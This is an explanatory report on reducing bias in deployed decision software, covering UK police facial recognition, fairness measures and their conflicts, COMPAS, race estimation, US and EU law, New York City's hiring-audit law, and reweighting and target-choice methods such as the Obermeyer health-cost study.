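# Debiasing algorithms, explainability methods and contract terms: how they reduce ethical risks in deployed AI systems, and where they fail

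## What goes wrong in deployed AI systems, and the three kinds of remedy

Banks, employers, welfare offices and police forces use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a benefits inspection or a visit from a detective. Much of this software searches records of past cases for patterns that link facts about people to some outcome, then applies those patterns to new people. Two common complaints about these systems are that their errors or refusals fall more heavily on one group than on another, and that nobody can explain why they produced a particular result. Organisations can choose from three kinds of remedy. Debiasing algorithms change the data, the model or its outputs so that groups fare more equally. Explainability methods produce an account of how the system reached a result. Contract terms set out what the seller of the system must disclose, permit and pay for.

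### From inputs to a decision

A decision system uses information about a person to calculate a score, then compares the score with a threshold to make a decision. A bank, for example, might score applicants on income and repayment history and lend only to those above the threshold. If the bank raises the threshold, it lends to fewer people who will default but refuses more people who would have repaid. Lowering it has the opposite effect.

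British police use a system with the same parts to search the Police National Database. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, perhaps a still from a security camera, and the software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs. It gives each photograph a similarity score and lists those above the threshold as candidates. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test, a trained operator then checks the candidates by eye, and an investigator must look for other evidence before acting. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

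A mistake here puts at risk the person whose custody photograph wrongly appears on the list, rather than the person in the uploaded picture. UK forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by late 2025. But in the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a Tennessee woman who spent nearly six months in jail after a face match tied her to a fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

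### Who can see and change what

The vendor, in this case Cognitec, builds the system and sells or licenses it. It has access to the training data and the model's inner workings, and it can retrain the model, but it may never learn what happened to the people concerned. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. In the police case, the Home Office as buyer and the forces as users share that role. A deployer sees the inputs, the outputs and some of the consequences. It can move the threshold, train its staff or stop using the system, but it usually cannot alter the model.

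The affected person sees at most the decision, and someone whose photograph comes up in a police search may not see even that. A regulator can demand information and sometimes forbid a use, but only if it knows there is something to ask about. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the face search was biased. Ministers knew by October 2024, according to the parliamentary record in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, found out more than a year later. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police.

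### Counting the errors

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan, and lends to everyone the model predicts will repay. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would repay, and get the loan | 720 | 480 |
| Would not repay | 200 | 400 |
| Would not repay, and get the loan | 60 | 80 |
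| Base rate | 80% | 60% |
| Selection rate | 78% | 56% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 20% |

The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the predicted outcome, here repayment. The selection rate is the share that receives the favourable decision. The true positive rate is how often the model correctly predicts repayment for people who would repay, and the false positive rate is how often it wrongly predicts repayment for people who would not.

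Group B gets fewer loans partly because its reliable payers are less likely to be approved than group A's, and partly because it has fewer reliable payers. If the model had group A's error rates for both groups, the bank would approve 540 of group B's 600 reliable payers and 120 of the other 400, or 660 people. The gap in selection rates would shrink from 22 points to 12 but would not close, because a model that predicts better than chance cannot equalise both error rates and selection rates between groups with different base rates. A real bank could not fill in the whole table, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

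In a face search, a positive is a match, which can harm the person matched. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a candidate. The National Physical Laboratory tested the police system with pictures of 401 volunteers and a reference set of about 180,000 custody photographs (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects (9.9% for Black women).

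At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives, but it also found fewer true matches. With no threshold, it had put the right person at the top of the list in 99.9% of searches. At 0.9 it found that person in 91.9%, with rates of 98% for Asian, 91% for White and 87% for Black subjects. The stricter setting therefore removed a large inequality in false positives in the test but introduced a smaller one in true matches. These percentages do not transfer directly to police work, because false positives depend on how many photographs the software searches, and the live database is about a hundred times larger than the test set.

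### Where bias enters

Two systems can show the same unequal result for different reasons. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves because its training data had included too few. Her colleague has a model that rates women as unsuitable for jobs more often than men. He also collects more records of women, but his model doesn't improve. It was trained on ratings by human assessors, and if those assessors marked women down, the new records contain the same bias.

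A badly chosen target causes similar trouble. Developers often want to predict something they cannot observe, so they use a proxy, a variable that stands in for it. Suresh and Guttag give the examples of arrests as a proxy for crimes and prescribed painkillers as a proxy for a patient's pain. If police patrol one district more heavily, they arrest its residents more often for the same conduct, and even a model that predicts arrests perfectly will overstate crime there.

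One cause is too little training data about some groups. About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, came from the United States and 1% from China. Image classifiers trained on it did worse on some categories, such as "bridegroom", when the picture came from Pakistan or India. Even a representative sample can include too little data about a small group, because a group that makes up 5% of the population supplies only 5% of the examples.

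Bias can also develop after a model is finished. A model trained on data from Boston may give misleading results in Indianapolis, or in Boston thirty years later. The way a system is used may also change. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, lists the shift from assisting people to acting alone as a separate source of bias. This shift can happen without a formal decision. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian story, reports that the police inspectorate found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a face match was intelligence, not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on matches and taken inappropriate action.

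The cause of the gap in the police software is less clear, because the laboratory measured only the gap's size. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes Cognitec as saying that upgrades had since "significantly minimized bias". The Home Office was running version 5.5 when 5.9 was current. If Cognitec is right, at least part of the cause lay in the model. However, Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that newer software across the industry still shows such gaps in the latest tests by the US standards institute NIST.

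### Why nobody can explain a decision

Sometimes an explanation exists but the vendor withholds it to protect trade secrets. Public bodies withhold explanations too, as when the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the face search uses. (The Home Office puts the chance of returning a true match at over 99% in the setting police use, while the laboratory got 91.9% at a threshold of 0.9, which suggests that police use a lower one.) A contractual or legal duty to disclose helps against such secrecy, whereas no explainability method does.

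In other cases the information is available, but the reader lacks the skill to use it. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, point out that transparency can mean just handing over information as it stands. In their example of a partly self-driving car, an engineer investigating a crash needs a detailed record of everything the software did, while the driver needs to know only that the car has not recognised the cyclist ahead. Someone refused a loan is in the driver's position and needs either an explanation in ordinary words or an expert to act for them.

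Complexity is a different obstacle because it prevents experts from understanding decisions too. Training sets a neural network's internal rules in the form of a great many numbers, and its engineers cannot tell from those numbers why it made a particular decision. Publishing them all would therefore not explain the decision. It helps to use a method that approximates the model's behaviour in terms people can follow, or to replace the model with a simpler one.

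### The three families of remedy

Debiasing algorithms differ in where they intervene. Some change the training data, for instance by giving certain cases more weight. Some add a constraint during training that favours models with smaller gaps between groups. Others adjust the outputs of a trained model, typically by setting a separate threshold for each group. Earlier interventions require more access. Reweighting requires the training data and the means to retrain the model, while changing a threshold requires only the model's scores and, if the threshold varies by group, a record of each person's group.

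Explainability methods give people grounds to question a decision but don't change it. A global explanation describes how the system works overall, and a local one explains a single result. Local explanations include feature attributions, which score each input's contribution to the output, and counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the inputs would have changed the decision ("with £3,000 more income you would have got the loan"). The risk specific to explainability methods is that an explanation can be clear and plausible but wrong about what produced the output. Researchers say such an explanation lacks faithfulness.

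Contract terms govern the relationship between vendor and deployer. The deployer can bargain for test results for each group, for upgrades, or for an audit right, which lets the deployer or someone acting for it inspect or test the system. It can also ask for an indemnity, the vendor's promise to cover specified losses. These terms affect whether the deployer can discover that a model needs repair and who pays if nobody repairs it, but they do not repair the model. The people affected by the system's decisions are not parties to the contract and usually cannot enforce it.

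### What makes a remedy adequate

A remedy is an adequate response to a given harm if it acts on the cause, its user has the access required to apply it, someone can measure its effect in actual use, and someone has the power to act when it fails.

The hiring engineer misidentified the cause and used a remedy for sparse data when the problem was prejudiced labels. Often, the people using a system can't apply the right remedy because they lack access to the part that needs fixing. If the fault lies in a vendor's training data, a police force can still raise the threshold, which limits the harm but doesn't correct the data.

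Gaps between groups are hard to measure, partly because many deployers have no record of people's ethnicity. The National Physical Laboratory could compare groups because its volunteers had stated theirs. Group size is another difficulty. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that standard measures often flag gaps that are essentially noise in small groups, such as people of one ethnicity, sex and age band, while fixed cut-offs miss real gaps in large groups. Ferrara proposes calculating the smallest gap that could be detected in a group of a given size. A test that finds no gap does not rule out one smaller than this.

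In the police case, the forces that wanted the leads had the power to get a remedy for bias withdrawn, and the people in the photographs had no say. After the warning of September 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, according to its own documents. Wilding and Boffey report that it reversed the order the next month because forces complained of losing leads, after the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. That share includes wrong candidates as well as right ones, so it cannot show how many real suspects the forces missed because of the higher threshold.

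An outside body can change that balance. The Federation of American Scientists notes that US regulators banned one company from using facial recognition in its shops for five years, citing more false positives in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities. In Britain, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced an independent watchdog for police use of the technology. The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm that it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups.

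### Whether to use the system at all

All of this assumes that the system should be running. *Beyond Debiasing*, a study by Balayn and Gürses for the campaign network European Digital Rights, which commissioned it, argues that a focus on debiasing leaves that assumption unexamined and lets vendors decide what counts as discrimination and when they have done enough about it. Balayn and Gürses think lawmakers should decide these things. They would keep debiasing for the narrow applications that suit it.

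The face search gives their argument some support. Suppose the software had the same error rate for every group, but police uploaded more pictures of young Black men than of anyone else. If false matches tend to resemble the person pictured, young Black men would still wrongly appear on more lists, and no adjustment to the algorithm would fix that. Declining to use a system is also a practical option. Amsterdam did this with a welfare model after trying to debias it.

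The usual objection to switching off the software is that this does not remove bias, because the decision goes back to people, who rely on mental shortcuts, disagree with one another and leave no score for an auditor to examine. The objection is a good one where the system replaces a human process and somebody has counted the errors of both. The published police figures do not allow that comparison, because the laboratory tested the software alone, without the officers' review. The objection is weaker still where the software does something that people never did. No officer ever compared one photograph with 19 million others by eye, so for most people in the database the search created a new risk of false suspicion.

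## How bias is measured, and why the measures conflict

People can disagree about which group a system favours even when they look at the same decisions. The bank in the invented example lent to 78% of group A and 56% of group B, and it refused a larger share of group B's reliable payers, which looks like bias against group B. But 92% of group A's borrowers would repay (720 of 780), compared with 86% of group B's (480 of 560), which looks like leniency towards group B. Both sets of figures are correct, so someone has to decide which gap to close before anyone can debias the system.

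### Four measures and the harms they detect

Demographic parity means equal selection rates across groups. An auditor can use it to detect exclusion, whatever the cause, without knowing who would have repaid a loan or done a job well. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting who will commit another crime. The measure also doesn't take into account who is chosen within each group, so a bank could reach parity by lending to members of one group at random.

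US employers usually express the comparison as a ratio. Under a federal guideline called the four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The bank's ratio is 56/78, or 0.72, so it would fail. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). A ratio can also mislead about the size of the gap between groups. Selection rates of 99% and 80% are 19 percentage points apart but pass at 0.81, while rates of 3% and 2% are 1 point apart but fail at 0.67.

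Equalized odds means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. It detects whether errors, such as a bank refusing reliable payers or police suspecting innocent people, fall more heavily on one group. Checking it requires the true outcomes, and if the records of those outcomes are biased, the measure is biased too.

Calibration means that a score corresponds to the same likelihood in every group, so about 70% of the people given a score of 70% have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. Without it, a loan officer who treats equal scores equally will misjudge one group. But a calibrated score can still ignore differences between individuals. Suppose both groups repay at the same rate within each postcode, and a bank scores every applicant by the average repayment rate in their postcode. The scores are calibrated for both groups, yet the bank turns away every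 reliable payer in the poorer postcodes.

Predictive parity, a related measure for yes-or-no decisions, compares how often positive predictions are right across groups. That share is the positive predictive value (PPV), and by this measure the bank looked lenient towards group B.

### Why the measures conflict

Closing one gap can widen another. If the bank gave group B the same error rates as group A, its ratio of selection rates would rise to 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold. But it would then approve 660 people in group B, of whom only 540 (82%) would repay. The gap in repayment rates between the two groups' borrowers would grow from under 7 percentage points to more than 10.

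A public dispute over how to measure bias began in 2016 with COMPAS, software that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the vendor, replied that high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both groups. Using ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, Chouldechova confirmed both findings and showed that when high-risk ratings were correct equally often for these two groups, some difference in error rates was unavoidable.

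Her proof only requires counting. Call the base rate p, so that among N people, pN have the predicted outcome. The system misses a share of them, the false negative rate (FNR), and correctly flags the other (1−FNR) × pN. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1−p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

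FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ as well. Take a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 2,000 people:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have the outcome | 1,000 | 400 |
| Have it, and the system flags them | 700 | 280 |
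| Do not have the outcome | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Do not have it, and the system flags them | 175 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

In both groups, 80% of flags are correct and the system identifies 70% of true cases. Yet people without the outcome are four times as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate. Lowering that group's false positive rate to 4.4% while keeping the PPV at 0.8 would mean missing 82.5% of its true cases instead of 30%. Raising the other group's false positive rate to 17.5% would reduce its PPV to 0.5, with 280 people flagged wrongly and 280 flagged correctly.

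Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They set three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and the same for people who do not. A scoring system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to all three only if one of those exceptions nearly holds. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to scores assigned by people as well as by software.

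These results do not justify every gap in false positive rates, however large. If the PPV were 0.95 instead of 0.8, the false positive rates in the table would be 3.7% and 0.9%, so the gap is smaller when the system is more accurate. Base rates of 51% and 49% would produce very little gap. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times that for white defendants. ProPublica found a larger ratio, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

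The base rates may also be inaccurate. Reoffending is usually measured by new arrests, so uneven policing can inflate p for one group. The formula then describes the accuracy of predictions about arrests rather than about crime.

### Choosing a measure

Arithmetic can establish the drawbacks of each choice but not who should bear them. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

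With COMPAS, keeping the PPV equal puts more of the burden on Black defendants who will not reoffend, some of whom may wait for trial in jail because of a wrong rating. Equalising the false positive rates by using a separate threshold for each race would spare some of them. It would also mean detaining white defendants at a risk level at which Black defendants go free, and the people released might commit further crimes. Both positions have reasonable defenders. The choice also depends on how the score is used. If a high rating led to drug treatment instead of jail, a false positive would do much less harm and a missed case would matter more.

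A deployer therefore has to say which error it considers worse, and for whom, before it runs the test. Otherwise it can calculate several measures and report whichever looks best.

### Testing without a record of race

All these measures require knowing which group each person belongs to. Deleting race or sex from the inputs does not remove this need, because other inputs can carry the same information, as Ferrara explains. The deletion also leaves the deployer unable to check for bias. Yet US rules generally forbid lenders from asking applicants about race, except for mortgages, where lenders must collect it. Employers may ask, but many applicants decline to answer.

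One way round this is to estimate race from surname and address. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), for health insurers that had no record of their members' race. It starts with census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname, then adjusts them for where the person lives. Suppose half the people with some surname are Black and half are white, and that Black people in the country are four times as likely as white people to live in a particular neighbourhood. The method then gives someone with that surname and address an 80% chance of being Black. Meta uses estimates of this kind to check who sees its housing ads.

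Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so for them the estimate depends heavily on the address and is weakest in mixed neighbourhoods. Surnames that people take when they marry also cause mistakes. The method also assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within a racial group.

These errors can distort a measured gap in either direction. If an analyst counts as Black only people with a probability above 80%, the sample will come mainly from segregated neighbourhoods. Where those are poorer than average, the sample will have lower loan approval rates than Black applicants as a whole, and the gap will look too large. The analyst can instead count each person partly towards each group, in proportion to the probabilities. But if a lender treats Black and white neighbours with the same surname differently, this method averages their results together and makes the gap look too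 small. BISG is therefore more useful for finding a large gap among thousands of people than for measuring a small one. It is a poor basis for decisions about individuals, and it does not help measure gaps by disability.

European law starts from the opposite position. Data protection rules treat ethnicity, religion and health, but not sex or age, as special categories that organisations may process only on limited grounds. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for vendors of high-risk systems, a class that includes many hiring and credit tools. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, widened that exception.

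Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the conditions in the new Article 4a. A vendor of a high-risk system may process such data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It must limit re-use, keep the data secure and delete the data once the bias is corrected. The amendment extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems. In January 2026, before the change became law, the EU's data protection authorities advised keeping the strict necessity test, the National Law Review reported. A deployer that never recorded ethnicity now has a clearer legal basis for collecting it, but still has to persuade people to provide it.

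### What US law allows after a test

American employment law allows employers to measure a gap between groups but restricts the use of race to close it. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has barred employers from adjusting test scores, or setting different pass marks, by race, religion, sex or national origin. An employer whose hiring test has an impact ratio of 0.7 therefore cannot lower the pass mark only for the group that does worse. It can look for a different test, or remove questions unrelated to the job, and give the new version to everyone.

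Disparate impact was largely the reason to look for a gap. Under this doctrine, a neutral rule can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer cannot justify it as necessary for the job. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped the doctrine. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has since done the same.

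In an opinion issued on 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results alone and push employers towards decisions based on race. The EEOC also plans to repeal the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. In its agenda, the agency projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

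The opinion does not change the statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, as can people suing under state law. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing. A test that finds a gap may give a plaintiff evidence, and a correction that takes race into account may lead to a claim from people it disadvantages. An employer that stops testing can still be sued for disparate impact, and it loses the chance to fix the problem before anyone sues.

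### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City requires this kind of measurement for some hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

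The audit checks for demographic parity. For software that selects candidates, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of them, then divides each rate by the rate of the most-selected group to get an impact ratio. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software. The audit also doesn't cover age, disability or whether the people selected do the job well.

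For software that gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss most of the harm when an employer interviews only the top few candidates. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, and 55% of one group and 45% of the other score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews the top 5% of all applicants, it will interview about 6.3% of the higher-scoring group and 3.7% of the other, a ratio of 0.59.

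For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) sent 155 student investigators to the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule human judgement. Two employers can therefore use the same software when only one of them needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and outsiders cannot check that decision.

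Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more. Employers with bad results may therefore be the least likely to publish. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8.

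Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 116 audits posted by 31 organisations, some of them vendors. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, had one. In this larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. (An audit reports many ratios, so most of its figures can pass while one fails.)

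The data behind the figures was often poor. Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Where the number of applicants with missing data was known, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could fall if all of them belonged to the group in question. On that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. Some audits used test data instead of real hiring records, which the rules permit when an employer has too few records, and one auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. The rules also permit pooling data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that contains little or nothing about its own applicants.

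In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 was "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

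Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out bias audits.) The department promised to handle complaints better and check published audits more closely, but it declined to set up a process for finding violators nobody had complained about, citing limited resources. That is a serious gap, because applicants can hardly complain about software that an employer has not disclosed.

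A lack of resources may now be less of an obstacle. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research division under a new mayor, and lists algorithmic decisions among its priorities. But the city's audit rule takes its racial and sex categories from a workforce report that large employers file with the EEOC. The EEOC voted to abolish that report in December 2026, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026), so the city may need to write its own list of categories.

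## Changing the training data and the target

When an audit finds a gap between groups, the earliest place to try to close it is the training data. Whoever trains the model, usually the vendor, can change how much each past case counts, add or remove cases, alter what the records contain, or pick a different outcome to predict.

### Reweighting

Suppose a bank trains a model on the records of 100 past loan applicants, 50 from each of two groups. Its loan officers approved 30 people in group A and 10 in group B. The model will tend to reproduce this difference even if group membership is not an input, because other inputs can act as proxies for it.

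Reweighting leaves the records as they are but gives some of them more influence. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error on past cases, and an error on a case with a weight of 2 adds twice as much to that total. The usual formula, devised by Kamiran and Calders, is:

w(a,y) = P(a)P(y) / P(a,y)

Here a is the group and y is the outcome. P(a) is the group's share of the data, P(y) is the outcome's share, and P(a,y) is the share of cases that have both. The numerator is the share that a combination of group and outcome would have if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. For approved applicants in group A, the weight is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3, or 0.67. For those in group B, it is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.1, or 2.

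| | Cases | Weight | Weighted count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, approved | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Group A, refused | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Group B, approved | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Group B, refused | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

After weighting, each group counts as 20 approvals and 30 refusals. Developers can also search for weights by trial and error. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared such a search with the formula on eleven public datasets. The search could find better compromises between accuracy and fairness, and it helped on the most datasets when the aim was demographic parity.

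The formula pushes a model towards demographic parity whether or not the developer wants that. This is reasonable if the 30 and the 10 reflect prejudice among loan officers, but it can do damage if the groups really differ. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) showed this with simulated patients whose true condition was known. In one set-up, a minority made up 20% of the patients, and 13.5% of its members had the illness, compared with 10% of the majority. With reweighting, the model missed 36.8% of the minority's cases, up from 30.7%, which is about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group.

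The gap between the groups' miss rates narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from the minority's miss rate rising. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. A developer who looked only at accuracy and the size of the gap would have concluded that the fix had no downside.

The weights pull each group's predicted risk towards the overall rate, which distorts predictions more for small groups. In this example, the overall rate is 10.7%, close to the majority's 10% and well below the minority's 13.5%.

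Reweighting can also partly correct for errors in the records. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, for which US clinics screen fewer women from ethnic minorities. If these women's recorded rate is therefore lower than their true rate, reweighting would correct part of the error by raising their predicted risk. So a developer needs evidence about the labels before using the formula. Ionescu and colleagues recommend it where selection rates ought to be equal and evidence shows that the system selects too many people from one group and too few from another. They also advise comparing each group's error rates before and after reweighting.

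### Resampling, synthetic data and proxy repair

Resampling has the same purpose as reweighting but changes the number of records. In the bank's data, a developer could drop ten of group A's approvals, duplicate each of group B's, and adjust the refusals to match. Resampling works even with training software that does not accept weights, but it discards real cases or repeats a few of them many times, and a model can overfit to the peculiarities of those few.

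Synthetic data replaces the duplicates with invented records that resemble real ones. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that two such methods, Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate, aim for a better balance between fairness and performance but still make models less accurate. Invented records also add little information to the originals. Variations on the old photographs might have done little to improve Suresh and Guttag's smile detector, and synthetic hiring records would have copied the assessors' prejudice.

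A different approach is to repair proxies such as income or postcode. The crudest repair is to delete them, but other proxies may remain. A developer can instead keep the variable and remove the part that group membership predicts, for example by replacing each person's income with their rank within their own group. This discards useful information if the income difference between groups affects who can repay. The deployer must also know every applicant's group to calculate the rank.

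Xiao and colleagues propose changing the recorded group instead. Their method relabels some people from the favoured group who had good outcomes as members of the other group, until group and outcome are uncorrelated. In the bank example, it would relabel about 17 of group A's 30 approved applicants as group B, leaving about 40% of each group approved. A second version adjusts the number relabelled to offset the effect of proxies.

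On ten standard test tasks, the method raised the true positive rate of disadvantaged groups by an average of 17.5%. It cut three measures of bias by 47% to 58%, a few points more than the best earlier methods, and its lead was larger when it reduced bias on several attributes at once. All of these results come from benchmark data rather than systems in use. The method also changes only group membership in the records, so it has no effect on a model that does not take group membership as an input. Discrimination law often rules out that input in lending and hiring.

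### Predicting illness instead of cost

None of these methods changes the target, which is what the model is trained to predict. If the target is the wrong one, balancing the training data may not help. The best-known example comes from American health care.

US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to identify the patients who seem to need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

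Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, insurance costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Unusually for outside researchers, they also knew the algorithm's inputs and its target. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost over the coming year, without using race as an input, and the hospital treated that cost as a proxy for need.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for white patients. The algorithm still predicted costs well, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons that include difficulty getting to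 appointments, mistrust of the health system and bias among doctors. Because of this gap in costs, even an accurate prediction of cost would understate Black patients' illness.

The researchers estimated the harm by simulating a fairer list, replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%. They measured the effect of changing the target separately, by training three new models on the same data, though the 46.5% figure is sometimes mistaken for that effect.

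| Model trained to predict | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the prediction target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which is a drawback only if the goal is to find expensive patients.

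Reweighting could have made this system worse. Black patients made up about 12% of the data and 17.7% of the automatic group, so the algorithm already favoured them by the standard of demographic parity. Weights that evened out high costs between the races would have tended to lower their share of that group.

Doctors' judgement did not close the gap either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had chosen the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score level.

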